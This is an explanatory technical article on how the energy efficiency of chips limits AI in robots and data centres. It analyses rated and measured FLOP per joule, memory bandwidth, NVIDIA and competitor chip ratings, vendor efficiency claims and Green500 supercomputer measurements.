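# Energy efficiency of computing hardware as a limit on robots and general-purpose AI

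## What performance per watt measures and how it could limit AI

Performance per watt is the amount of computing a processor delivers for each watt of power it draws. It matters most where power is limited, as in battery-powered machines such as phones, drones and walking robots, and in data centres whose grid connections have a fixed capacity. Modern AI runs in both settings. An AI model is a neural network, a large collection of learned numbers called weights, and running one consists mostly of multiplying and adding those numbers, often billions of times for a single word of output. Energy efficiency could therefore limit robots and general-purpose AI, though chip supply, cost, memory, networks or software may set a lower limit.

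### Operations, joules and number formats

The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A joule is a quantity of energy, and a watt is a rate, one joule per second. Dividing a processor's speed by its power therefore cancels the seconds:

(FLOP/s) ÷ W = (FLOP/s) ÷ (J/s) = FLOP/J

Performance per watt and operations per joule are the same quantity. Operations per joule is often more convenient for robots, because a battery stores energy, which is measured in joules.

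Some operations use more energy than others, partly because of their number format, which sets how many bits the processor uses to store each number. FP64 uses 64 bits, FP32 uses 32, and so on down to FP4. Formats with fewer bits round more coarsely or cover a narrower range of values, but they need smaller circuits and move less data. NVIDIA (2022) launched the H100, an accelerator (a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI), with two kinds of FP8, one with more precision and the other with more range. Both take half the storage of FP16 and run twice as fast.

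A chip's rated performance per watt depends heavily on the number format. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 34 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) in FP64 and 3,958 in FP8. At the chip's maximum power draw of 700 W, that is 0.05 trillion and 5.7 trillion operations per joule, respectively. The FP8 figure assumes sparsity, a technique that saves work when many of the numbers are zero. Without it, the figure is half as high, according to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet. In FP16 without sparsity, the chip is rated at 989 TFLOP/s, or about 1.4 trillion operations per joule. Comparing two chips therefore requires checking both the format and the sparsity assumption.

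### What the rated figures leave out

A chip's peak performance is the rate it would reach if its arithmetic units never waited for data. Sustained performance is the rate it reaches on a real workload, and utilisation is sustained performance divided by peak performance. Utilisation can be low even on a favourable program such as matrix multiplication. Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Pagoda*, ran matrix multiplications on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin AGX, a compact computer for machines that operate outside data centres. They measured 14.7 TFLOP/s in FP32, which is 35% of the rated 42 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA's own benchmark program reached only 17 TFLOP/s. The researchers caution that the rating, which is based on a rule-of-thumb conversion from 8-bit integer speeds, may be unrealistically high.

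Thermal design power is the power a chip is rated to draw, and its cooling is rated to remove as heat, under heavy load. For the H100, it is 700 W. Dividing peak FLOP/s by thermal design power gives a rated efficiency, which is a conventional figure, not measured efficiency.

Performance per watt also depends on the system boundary, meaning whether the power figure covers the chip, the module, the rack, the whole building or the whole robot. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, estimated the difference between chip power and site power for a data centre at peak load, mostly from the specifications of one NVIDIA system. By its estimate, for each watt supplied to a GPU (a graphics processor, the most common kind of accelerator), the rest of the server draws 0.53 W. Network switches and management machines multiply that total by 1.14, and cooling and conversion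 losses multiply it again by 1.4. The site therefore draws 2.44 W for each watt supplied to its GPUs, which receive about 40% of its power.

What a study counts can change its published result as much as the hardware does. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, by Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google (2025), puts the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours, including the host computers, idle machines in reserve and the building's overhead. Counting mainly the active accelerators, as earlier work commonly did, gives 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt. The ratio between these figures happens to match Epoch AI's, but the two ratios are made up differently, since Google's includes idle machines and a building overhead of only about 10%.

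### From watts to usable computing

These definitions combine into one identity:

usable FLOP/s = power available × rated FLOP per joule × utilisation

The H100 is rated at about 1.4 × 10^12 FP16 operations per joule, which is used here as a reference, though newer chips are rated higher. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, a 100 W computer on a robot with this efficiency would deliver 4.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 42 TFLOP/s. A 100 MW data centre would deliver a million times as much if all its power reached the accelerators. With Epoch AI's overhead factor of 2.44, only about 41 MW does, enough for about 58,500 H100s.

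| Case | Power reaching accelerators | Peak FLOP/s (FP16) | Usable FLOP/s at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot computer, 100 W | 100 W | 1.4 × 10^14 | 4.2 × 10^13 |
| Data centre, 100 MW, no overhead | 100 MW | 1.4 × 10^20 | 4.2 × 10^19 |
| Data centre, 100 MW, overhead of 2.44 | 41 MW | 5.7 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^19 |

The robot's row is optimistic because robot computers have overheads too, such as the 17.9 W the Orin draws before it computes anything. The identity can also err in the other direction, because it assumes a chip draws its full rated power even while waiting for data, when it may draw less. Neither correction matters much for an estimate meant to be right within a factor of two or three.

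The identity also works with energy in place of power. If a battery gives the robot's computer one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules, the computer can perform about 1.5 × 10^18 operations. At 100 W, that energy lasts ten hours.

### Efficiency or raw compute

For a system with a fixed power limit, a shortage of energy efficiency and a shortage of raw compute are the same problem. If a robot is limited to 100 W, its designer can get more FLOP/s only from more FLOP per joule or better utilisation, and cannot use a faster chip that needs 300 W. The two shortages differ only when chips, money, memory or network capacity limits the system before power does.

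The limit a system reaches first is its binding constraint. The test for it is to relax one limit in thought, hold the others still, and see whether the useful output rises. For power against chips the arithmetic is simple:

peak FLOP/s = the smaller of (power × FLOP per joule) and (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

If the operator of the 100 MW site can obtain only 30,000 H100s, they will use about half of the available power. A new chip with the same speed at half the wattage would then lower the electricity bill but add no computing. If the operator can buy as many chips as it likes, the grid connection is the limit, and the same new chip would double the site's output.

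Electricity costs could also limit AI. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, compared the price of an H100, then about $30,000, with the cost of powering it for five years, about $3,000 at 700 W and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, doubling the chip's efficiency saves a buyer $1,500, while halving its price saves $15,000. Including the whole site's overhead raises the electricity cost to perhaps $7,500, still less than the price of the chip. But much of that price is the seller's markup, and Ho and colleagues note that power costs are becoming comparable to the cost of manufacture. If chip prices fell towards that cost, electricity would set a minimum price for computing, however cheap the hardware became.

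Memory binds in a less visible way, through the utilisation term.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch them. Most of a large model's weights are stored in DRAM, the main memory, on chips separate from the arithmetic units. Ho and colleagues collected typical energies for each step, in picojoules (pJ, 10^-12 J) and femtojoules (fJ, a thousandth of a picojoule). The last two columns below show their figures converted to a 16-bit number.

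| Step | Energy | For one 16-bit number | Compared with one FP16 operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 operation | about 150 fJ | 0.15 pJ | 1 |
| Moving a bit across the chip | 600 fJ per bit | 9.6 pJ | 64 |
| Moving a bit off the chip | 1–10 pJ per bit | 16–160 pJ | 110–1,100 |
| Reading a bit from DRAM | about 5 pJ per bit | 80 pJ | 530 |

Reading one number from memory thus takes as much energy as about 530 operations on it, because of the wiring. To send a bit, a circuit must charge a wire, and the energy this takes rises with the wire's length and the square of the voltage. Transistors have shrunk with each generation of chips, which has reduced the energy used for arithmetic, but the capacitance of a centimetre of wire (the charge it holds per volt) has stayed at about 2 picofarads in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022.

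Ho and colleagues say their figures are illustrative, and the energy per bit depends on the kind of memory. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives approximate power and bandwidth figures that work out at about 3 pJ per bit for the newest stacked memory in data-centre accelerators and about 7 pJ for LPDDR5, the low-power memory in mobile devices and the Orin. Memory access also used far more energy than arithmetic in older chips. For the 45-nanometre generation, *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) lists 0.18 pJ for adding two 16-bit integers and 640 pJ for a DRAM access.

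What a program pays per operation depends on how often it reuses each byte it fetches. In the notation of *Power and Energy-efficiency Roofline Model for GPUs* (2018), with the FLOP per byte written as I:

energy per FLOP = energy of the arithmetic + (energy per byte from memory ÷ I)

Prashanthi and colleagues measured both terms on the Orin and found 3.86 pJ per FLOP and 141.38 pJ per byte. They add a third term for the computer's constant static power draw. They also counted the FLOP per byte of five common neural networks. BERT, an older language model, does about 60 FLOP per byte when it handles 64 inputs at once. A small LSTM, an even older type of network, does about 7 when predicting the next word. With static power included, the formula gives roughly 8 pJ per FLOP for BERT and 40 for the LSTM. The same computer, with the same power setting and number format, therefore uses about five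 times as much energy per FLOP on the LSTM as on BERT.

The same measurements show whether memory or arithmetic limits a program's speed. Dividing the Orin's measured peak of 14.7 TFLOP/s by its measured memory bandwidth of 164.4 GB/s gives about 89 FLOP per byte. A program that performs fewer FLOP than this for each byte it transfers is "memory-bound", because arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data, and one that performs more is "compute-bound". All five networks are memory-bound by this test.

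Large language models are the extreme case. They write their output one token (a short word or part of one) at a time, and without further measures each token requires a pass through all the weights. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) works through the example of a model with 7 billion weights in FP16, which reads 14 GB per token. At 20 pJ per bit, reading them takes 2.24 J. The Orin's measured energy per byte gives 2.0 J, while Ma and Patterson's figures for LPDDR5 give 0.8 J. The arithmetic takes only about 0.002 J, at 150 fJ per operation and with one multiplication and one addition per weight, so eliminating its energy use would barely lower the total.

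Reading memory also limits speed. An H100 reads memory at 3.35 TB/s, so it can pass through those 14 GB about 240 times a second, and the arithmetic then uses a third of one percent of the chip's peak. Data centres avoid most of this problem by batching, which means serving many users' requests with each pass through the weights. They also use the chip better while processing a user's input, because the model handles all the tokens at once and, as Ma and Patterson explain, arithmetic is often the limit. A robot's computer typically serves only the robot, so it has far less to batch. The 30% utilisation assumed above is therefore plausible for a busy data centre but could be many times too high for a robot that generates tokens one by one from a large model. The problem is smaller if the weights are stored in FP4, which cuts the reading to a quarter, and for image-recognition networks, which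 reuse their data much more.

Rated FLOP per joule can therefore rise a lot while the energy per token hardly changes. Ma and Patterson report that the FP64 speed of NVIDIA's GPUs grew 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold, and they expect the gap to widen.

Efficiency can also be measured by results instead of operations. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) divides a model's accuracy on a large set of questions by the average power the accelerator draws. For small models that can run on a personal computer, this ratio improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7. Average power does not account for how long an answer takes. Dividing accuracy by energy per question instead raises the hardware factor to 5.9 and the total to 18. On both measures, a large part of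 the gain came from models that do more with the same computing, which FLOP per joule does not measure.

### Two separate questions

A robot's computer and motors share a battery, so the running time on one charge is the battery's energy divided by the total power that the computer and everything else draw. The robot's body must also shed heat, which limits the power it can use, and this limit can be lower in hot surroundings. More operations per joule could allow tasks that are now out of reach, or a usefully longer running time. They might do neither if the motors use most of the energy, or if a computer elsewhere can run the model and send the results over a network (offloading).

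A data centre's energy use is limited by how much electricity it can obtain and what that electricity costs. Ma and Patterson write that power, space and carbon budgets often constrain data-centre capacity, which makes efficiency a major design target. Whether power is the binding constraint depends on whether the operator could get and pay for more chips if more power were available. Operators can also get around a power limit by building a second site, whereas a second battery adds weight that a robot's motors must carry.

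## Manufacturers' rated efficiency of AI chips and robot computers

Chip makers publish a peak speed and a thermal design power for many of their products, and dividing the first by the second gives the rated FLOP per joule. The baseline here is the 2022 H100. NVIDIA has brought out two generations since then. The first is Blackwell, and NVIDIA (2026) gives its ratings in a datasheet for the B200 and GB200 chips. NVIDIA describes an upgraded version, the GB300, in a technical post. The second generation is Vera Rubin, whose GPU is called Rubin. NVIDIA says it is in full production, and its ratings come from an NVIDIA datasheet of June 2026.

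The table lists dense speeds, which do not rely on sparsity. One PFLOP/s is a thousand TFLOP/s.

| Chip | Rated power | Peak PFLOP/s (FP16 / FP8 / FP4) | TFLOP per joule (FP16 / FP8 / FP4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 0.99 / 1.98 / none | 1.41 / 2.83 / none |
| H100 NVL | 400 W | 0.84 / 1.67 / none | 2.09 / 4.18 / none |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 2.25 / 4.5 / 9 | 2.25 / 4.50 / 9.00 |
| GB200 | 1,200 W | 2.5 / 5 / 10 | 2.08 / 4.17 / 8.33 |
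| GB300 | 1,400 W | 2.5 / 5 / 15 | 1.79 / 3.57 / 10.7 |
| Rubin | 1,800 W | 4 / 17.5 / 35 | 2.22 / 9.72 / 19.4 |

Rated efficiency in FP16 has barely changed since the first Blackwell chips. Rubin is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 but slightly less efficient than the B200. The GB300 is less efficient than the GB200 in FP16 because it draws more power at the same speed. *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a listing by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, shows improvements over the GB200 only in FP4 and memory. The large gains are in shorter number formats. An H100 performs two FP8 operations in the time of one FP16 operation, while Rubin performs more than four.

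Rubin's power figure is the least certain number in the table. NVIDIA gives 1,800 W in a footnote to some performance projections and marks the chip's specifications as preliminary. Tom's Hardware reported that NVIDIA had raised the chip's power limit to 2,300 W, along with its clock speed and memory bandwidth. At 2,300 W, the published 35 PFLOP/s would come to 15.2 TFLOP per joule instead of 19.4.

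### What a rating can and cannot show

The H100 NVL, a version of the H100 for ordinary servers, has 84% of the standard chip's speed on 57% of the power, so its rated efficiency is nearly 50% higher. The server builder Exxact also lists a 700 W version of Blackwell, the B100, at 7 PFLOP/s in dense FP4, or 10 TFLOP per joule against the B200's 9. Running a chip faster generally requires a higher voltage, which raises the energy of each operation. The last few percent of speed therefore take the most extra power, and an operator who sets a lower power limit can beat the rated efficiency.

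A manufacturer's rating is a firm upper limit on a chip's speed but only an approximate upper limit on its efficiency. The efficiency limit holds well enough for a chip running near full power, because real programs fall short of peak speed while power draw stays high. Readers cannot tell from the rating how much energy a chip uses on a real task, where moving data often takes more energy than arithmetic.

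Memory bandwidth per watt is a useful second rating for that reason. At rated power, the H100 can read 4.8 GB per joule. Rubin can read 12.2 GB per joule at the 22 TB/s listed in the June datasheet, or 10.7 GB at the 19.2 TB/s listed on NVIDIA's product page. The improvement over the H100 is therefore 2.2-fold to 2.6-fold, against 6.9-fold when Rubin's FP4 arithmetic is compared with the H100's FP8. A model that spends most of its time reading weights would see a gain closer to the bandwidth improvement.

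### Sparse ratings, short formats and a worked conversion

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's sparsity feature requires at least two of every four neighbouring values to be zero. The chip skips the zeros, but the sparse rating counts the skipped work as if the chip had done it. This doubles the rating of the H100, B200 and GB200. It raises the GB300's FP4 rating from 15 PFLOP/s dense to 20 sparse, and Rubin's from 35 to 50. Neural networks do not usually have zeros in this arrangement, so developers must remove weights to create it and check that the model still works. NVIDIA describes Rubin's version as an adaptive compression that preserves accuracy. Its datasheet labels the 50 PFLOP/s figure "inference" and the 35 "training", and identifies the first as sparse and the second as dense only in the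 footnotes.

An FP4 number can take only 16 values, so NVIDIA's variant, NVFP4, gives each block of 16 numbers a shared scaling factor in FP8. Each block then takes 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per number, so NVIDIA puts the memory saving relative to FP8 at about 1.8 times, not 2. NVIDIA also says that accuracy is nearly equal to FP8, often within about 1%, but a buyer would have to confirm this for the model in question.

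A comparison between two chips depends heavily on the basis used. The table below starts with the largest figure NVIDIA publishes for each chip, the H100 and Rubin, and converts both figures in steps.

| Basis | H100 | Rubin | Rubin ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest published speed | 3.96 PFLOP/s (sparse FP8) | 50 PFLOP/s (sparse FP4) | 12.6 |
| Divided by rated power | 5.65 TFLOP/J | 27.8 TFLOP/J | 4.9 |
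| Dense operations only | 2.83 TFLOP/J (FP8) | 19.4 TFLOP/J (FP4) | 6.9 |
| FP8 on both | 2.83 TFLOP/J | 9.72 TFLOP/J | 3.4 |
| FP16 on both | 1.41 TFLOP/J | 2.22 TFLOP/J | 1.6 |

Dividing by power removes the part of Rubin's advantage that comes from drawing 2.6 times as many watts. Excluding sparsity then widens the gap again, because sparsity raises the H100's rating by a factor of 2 and Rubin's by only 1.43. Using FP8 on both chips halves Rubin's figure, and using FP16 lowers it much further. The right row to use depends on the model. For a language model that runs well in FP4, 6.9 is a fair comparison, since the H100 has no FP4 hardware and would have to run the model in FP8. For a program that needs FP16, the advantage is 1.6.

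Del Sozzo and colleagues make the same objection to "Huang's law", a rapid trend in the peak performance of NVIDIA's chips. The trend mixes number formats from FP16 down to FP4, which they find nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. They also find it implausible that formats can keep getting shorter.

### Other makers' accelerators

Google's newest generally available accelerator is Ironwood, the seventh generation of its TPU (tensor processing unit). Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* gives 42.5 exaFLOP/s in FP8 for a cluster of 9,216 chips, or 4.6 PFLOP/s per chip. Google's *Ironwood* describes the chip as twice as efficient as the previous generation, Trillium, but this ratio alone does not give FLOP per joule. XPU.pub, a commentary site on processors, estimates that Ironwood needs about as much power as Blackwell. If that means 1,000 to 1,200 W, its efficiency is 3.8 to 4.6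 TFLOP per joule in FP8, about the same as the B200 and GB200.

According to ServeTheHome, the next TPU for training, the 8t, reaches 121 exaFLOP/s over 9,600 chips, or 12.6 PFLOP/s per chip in FP4, and has about twice Ironwood's performance per watt. If that comparison uses FP4 for the 8t and FP8 for Ironwood, the shorter format could account for all of the gain.

AMD's MI455X reaches 40 PFLOP/s in FP4, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with Rubin's 35. It would match Rubin's rated efficiency if it drew about 2,060 W and exceed it if it drew less. Amazon rates its Trainium3 at 2.52 PFLOP/s in FP8 but has expressed its efficiency as a multiple of the previous Trainium's, which again does not give a figure in FLOP per joule. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put Meta's MTIA at 2.1 TFLOP per joule in FP16, the highest of any accelerator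 it tracked at the time. That is 50% higher than the standard H100 and the same as the H100 NVL.

On these figures, none of NVIDIA's competitors clearly leads by a large factor at the same number format, but this conclusion is weak because the power ratings for AMD's and Amazon's chips are missing.

### From the chip to the rack and the site

NVIDIA sells Rubin mainly in racks of 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs). At 1,800 W each, the GPUs draw a total of 130 kW. The server maker Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a plan for such installations, provides cooling for 227 kW per rack, and 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* estimates 190 to 230 kW or more. At 227 kW, the rack's 2,520 PFLOP/s in dense FP4 is 11.1 TFLOP per joule, a little over half the chip's rating.

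The whole site needs even more power. Supermicro allots 5 MW to a unit of 1,152 GPUs, which lowers the figure to 8.1 TFLOP per joule. NVIDIA, however, specifies 40,000 GPUs and 1.4 million PFLOP/s for a 100 MW site, or 14 TFLOP per joule.

The difference comes from the power each plan allows per GPU. NVIDIA's plan allows 2.5 kW per GPU for the whole site, while Supermicro's allows 3.2 kW for the rack alone. NVIDIA bases its figure on MaxLPS, a set of power-management techniques that, according to NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, lets an operator install up to 40% more GPUs within the same power budget. This can be sensible, because real programs rarely drive every GPU to full power at once. But the 1.4 million PFLOP/s is 40,000 times the peak speed of one GPU. If a rack draws 227 kW at full load, the racks alone would need 126 MW to reach that speed. The site therefore probably cannot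 reach its rated speed within its rated power.

### Robot computers

NVIDIA's Jetson modules are the natural comparison because they use the same GPU architectures as its data-centre chips. NVIDIA rates the Jetson AGX Orin at 275 trillion 8-bit integer (INT8) operations per second with sparsity, at up to 60 W. It rates the Jetson T5000, the larger module of the newer Thor series, at 2,070 TFLOP/s in sparse FP4 at up to 130 W, and the smaller T4000 at 1,200 TFLOP/s at up to 70 W. The dense figures below are half these speeds.

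| Module | Rated power | Dense speed | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin | 60 W | about 138 TOPS (INT8) | 2.3 trillion |
| Jetson T5000 | 130 W | 1,035 TFLOP/s (FP4) | 8.0 trillion |
| Jetson T4000 | 70 W | 600 TFLOP/s (FP4) | 8.6 trillion |

In the same integer format, the H100 performs 2.8 trillion operations per joule. The A100, the data-centre chip that shares the Orin's architecture, performs 1.6 trillion, calculated from the figures in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*. The T5000 performs 8.0 trillion and the B200, which has the same Blackwell architecture, performs 9.0 trillion. Robot modules are therefore roughly as efficient as data-centre chips of their own generation, though the T5000 looks slightly less efficient than the B200.

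Even that small deficit may come from differences in what the power ratings cover. A Jetson module's rating includes its CPU and main memory as well as its GPU, whereas the B200's leaves out the CPU. NVIDIA also sells two GB200 GPUs and a CPU as one unit, which Exxact lists at 2,700 W. The unit's 20 PFLOP/s of dense FP4 comes to 7.4 TFLOP per joule, just below the T5000.

Rubin leads the T5000 by more, with a chip rating 2.4 times as high and a rack rating 1.4 times as high. Rubin is a newer generation of chip, and a robot module with the same architecture could presumably close much of the gap.

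Tesla designed the computer that it put into its cars in 2019 and rated it at 144 trillion INT8 operations per second on about 72 W, or 2.0 trillion operations per joule. That is more efficient than the A100, which came out a year later, and somewhat less efficient than the H100 and the Orin. Designing the chip for one narrow purpose evidently did not make it far more efficient than the others.

Robot modules fall much further behind data-centre chips on memory bandwidth per joule. The T5000 reads memory at 273 GB/s, or 2.1 GB per joule at rated power, against 7.7 GB for the B200 and 12.2 GB for Rubin. NVIDIA uses LPDDR memory in the Jetson modules, which costs less than the stacked memory of data-centre chips but is slower to read. A language model with 7 billion weights in FP4 takes up 3.5 GB, all of which the chip must read for each token when it generates tokens one at a time. This limits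 the T5000 to 78 tokens a second, which uses about 0.1% of its dense FLOP rating. A successor with twice the FLOP per joule and the same memory would be no faster.

### NVIDIA's claim of a millionfold gain

NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims that inference throughput per megawatt has risen 1,000,000-fold over six architecture generations. This is the number of tokens a data centre produces per second for each megawatt. It rises with anything that reduces the energy used per token, including better software, faster links between GPUs and less power for cooling, so a millionfold rise does not imply a millionfold rise in FLOP per joule.

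The text accompanying the total gives neither a model nor a response speed. NVIDIA has described some of the recent steps in more detail. In its Blackwell datasheet, it claims a 25-fold gain in energy efficiency for a GB200 rack over H100 servers. The workload is a language model with 1.8 trillion weights that receives 32,768 tokens of text and writes 1,024. Each user must get a first token within 5 seconds and every later one within 50 milliseconds. NVIDIA compares 65 air-cooled racks of H100 servers with one liquid-cooled GB200 rack, and the results are projections, not measurements.

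Much of the GB200's advantage over the H100 comes from the required response speed. A model of this size does not fit on one eight-GPU server, so the H100 servers must exchange data over a slower network. To meet the 50-millisecond deadline despite the delays, an operator has to serve fewer users in each batch. NVIDIA projects 3.5 tokens per second for each H100 and 116 for each GPU in the GB200 rack, where fast links connect all 72. With a looser deadline, the H100 servers could handle larger batches and the ratio would shrink.

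Rated FLOP per joule explains only a small part of the 25-fold gain. In dense FP8, the GB200 is 1.5 times as efficient as the H100, and moving from FP8 to FP4 raises this to 2.9 times, so the remaining factor of eight or nine must come from elsewhere. NVIDIA reports only a 12-fold gain for the B200 in air-cooled eight-GPU servers on nearly the same workload, although the B200's rated FLOP per joule is slightly higher than the GB200's. The difference comes from the links within the rack and the cooling.

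Claims about one pair of products also vary widely. NVIDIA has claimed that the GB300 improves on the H100's generation 5-fold in throughput per megawatt and 10-fold in response speed. It later claimed a gain of up to 50-fold on the model DeepSeek-R1, citing benchmark data from SemiAnalysis and crediting software improvements as well as hardware. A third figure is up to 15-fold on DeepSeek V4 Pro, for recorded sessions of AI agents writing software.

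NVIDIA's claims for Rubin's efficiency advantage range from 10-fold over the GB200 to 30-fold over the GB300, while its dense FP4 rating per joule is 2.3 times the GB200's and 1.8 times the GB300's. The 30-fold figure comes from NVIDIA's own measurements, which SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed when NVIDIA published them. Another 10-fold claim, for eight-GPU servers, is based on a chart in which NVIDIA ran Rubin with sparse FP4 and the B200 with dense FP4.

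Software alone can change throughput per unit of power by a large factor. SiliconANGLE reported that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, raised throughput per megawatt on GB200 racks more than fourfold in three months. The chips did not change, so their rated FLOP per joule stayed the same.

The full million-fold gain can be roughly divided into factors if the six generations are NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from Pascal (2016) to Rubin. NVIDIA rated the Pascal-based P100 at 21.2 TFLOP/s in FP16 and 300 W, or 0.07 TFLOP per joule. Rubin's rating per joule is 31 times as high in FP16 and 275 times as high in dense FP4, so the shorter format contributes a factor of about 9. That leaves a factor of roughly 3,600 for memory, links between GPUs, cooling, software and the choice of test. The choice of test may matter a great deal, because a P100 has only 16 GB of memory and would be extremely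 slow on a model with a trillion weights, which it was not designed to run.

Tokens per megawatt at a given response speed is still a relevant measure for a data-centre operator, whichever part of the system produced the gain. Little of the gain carries over to a robot, which has no rack of linked GPUs and doesn't serve many users at once. A robot benefits mainly from better arithmetic and memory, and from software improvements that also work on a single small chip.

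## Efficiency measured with a power meter

Rated efficiency is specified speed divided by specified power. Measuring efficiency requires running a program and metering the electricity used. The longest public record of such measurements comes from supercomputers. The TOP500 project, which ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year, also publishes the Green500. This list ranks the same machines by their speed on one benchmark per watt of power consumed (TOP500, 2026).

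### The Linpack benchmark

The benchmark is High Performance Linpack, which solves a very large set of linear equations in FP64. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, as in a neural network, but each number has 4 to 16 times as many bits as in the FP16 to FP4 formats used for AI. For n equations, it performs about ⅔n³ operations on a matrix of n² numbers. TOP500 lists n = 1,200,128 for KAIROS, a machine at the University of Toulouse that leads the Green500. Its run therefore takes about 1.15 × 10^18 operations on 11.5 TB of data, or 100,000 operations per byte.

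A program that reuses its data this much rarely has to wait for memory. KAIROS reached 3.05 PFLOP/s, 89% of its theoretical peak of 3.42. Programs that reuse little data reach a much smaller share of the peak. LineShine, the Chinese machine that ranks first on the TOP500, reaches 2,198 PFLOP/s on Linpack. On HPCG, a benchmark that puts much more strain on memory and the network, it reaches 22 PFLOP/s, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026), and no other machine scores higher. A Green500 figure therefore describes a machine near its best case, while an AI model that writes one token at a time is closer to the HPCG case.

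### What the operators meter

TOP500's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology* defines three quality levels for the power figure.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing nodes metered | A tenth of them, 15 nodes or 2 kW, whichever is largest (40 kW is always enough) | An eighth of them, 15 nodes or 10 kW, whichever is largest | All |
| Other equipment | Network, metered or estimated | Everything that takes part, metered or estimated | Everything that takes part, metered |
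| Period | Core phase of the run | Core phase and full run | Core phase and full run |
| Largest meter error | 5% | 2% | 1% |

The core phase is the main calculation, and it must last at least a minute. An operator who cannot meter the network has to substitute the highest power its components could draw, so any error understates the machine's efficiency. Level 1 measurements need not include the storage system or the computers that manage the jobs. Even Level 3 includes cooling devices inside the machine, such as fans, but not the building's chillers. A site therefore draws more power than the Green500 figure, perhaps about 1.4 times as much, based on Epoch AI's estimate of cooling and conversion losses.

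The figures for KAIROS and ROMEO-2025, the French machine in second place, are both Level 1 measurements. KAIROS leads by 3%, less than the meter error the rules allow, so the order of the top few places means little. The list is also incomplete. In *Trends in Energy-Efficient Supercomputing*, Feng, Strohmaier and colleagues (2020) counted 316 entries without a power figure in June 2020, about three-fifths of the total.

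### KAIROS's second, slower run

KAIROS took first place in November 2025, when TOP500 (2025) listed it at 73.28 billion FLOP/s per watt. It kept the lead with the same figure in June 2026, and ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that it still led in November 2026. But the June table lists KAIROS at 3.05 PFLOP/s and 46 kW, which is only 66 billion FLOP/s per watt.

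The higher number comes from a different run. Since the Green500 merged with the TOP500 in 2016, operators may submit one run tuned for speed and another tuned for low power. Feng and colleagues write that both runs must use the same full machine and the same problem size. KAIROS drew 46.18 kW in its fast run. In its power-optimised run it drew 33.46 kW and reached 2.45 PFLOP/s, or 73.2 GFLOP/s per watt, which matches the official figure apart from rounding.

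The operators presumably lowered the chips' clock speed, which the methodology names as a typical setting to adjust. Computing speed fell by 20% and power by 28%. Based on the operation count above, the slower run should have taken 7.8 minutes instead of 6.3 and used about 15.7 million joules instead of 17.5 million. Operators of three other small machines reduced speed by 15% to 21% and power by 22% to 30%, which raised efficiency by 7% to 15%.

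Based on these runs, an operator with 46 kW available could power 1.38 copies of KAIROS at the slow setting and get 11% more computing in total than from one copy at full speed. This would require buying 38% more chips. At the H100 prices that Ho and colleagues used, electricity costs about a tenth as much as the chip, so it would be a bad bargain for anyone who could buy more power instead. It makes sense only where the power supply is fixed and chips are plentiful.

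### Why efficiency falls with size, and by how much

In the table below, the "full-speed" column gives Linpack speed divided by the power drawn in the same run, and the last column gives the official Green500 figure. Both are in billions of FLOP per joule. All eight machines were on the June 2026 list.

| Machine | Main chip | Linpack speed (PFLOP/s) | Power | Full speed | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
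| KAIROS | NVIDIA GH200 | 3.05 | 46 kW | 66.0 | 73.3 |
| Levante GPU extension | NVIDIA GH200 | 6.75 | 110 kW | 61.5 | 69.4 |
| ROMEO-2025 | NVIDIA GH200 | 9.86 | 160 kW | 61.6 | 70.9 |
| JUPITER | NVIDIA GH200 | 1,000 | 15.8 MW | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| AMD Ouranos | AMD MI300A | 2.99 | 48 kW | 62.1 | 66.5 |
| HPC7 | AMD MI300A | 571.5 | 8.7 MW | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| El Capitan | AMD MI300A | 1,809 | 29.7 MW | 60.9 | 60.9 |
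| LineShine | LX2 (CPU only) | 2,198 | 42.2 MW | 52.1 | 52.1 |

TOP500 says that efficiency tends to fall slightly as a system grows, which gives small machines an advantage over large ones with the same technology. One reason is that a larger machine needs more layers of network switches to connect its chips. The EE HPC Working Group's *New Considerations for the Level 1 Measurement Methodology* (2014) noted increasing reports that networks take 10% to 20% of a system's power. The chips in a larger machine also spend more time waiting for data from one another, and they draw power while they wait.

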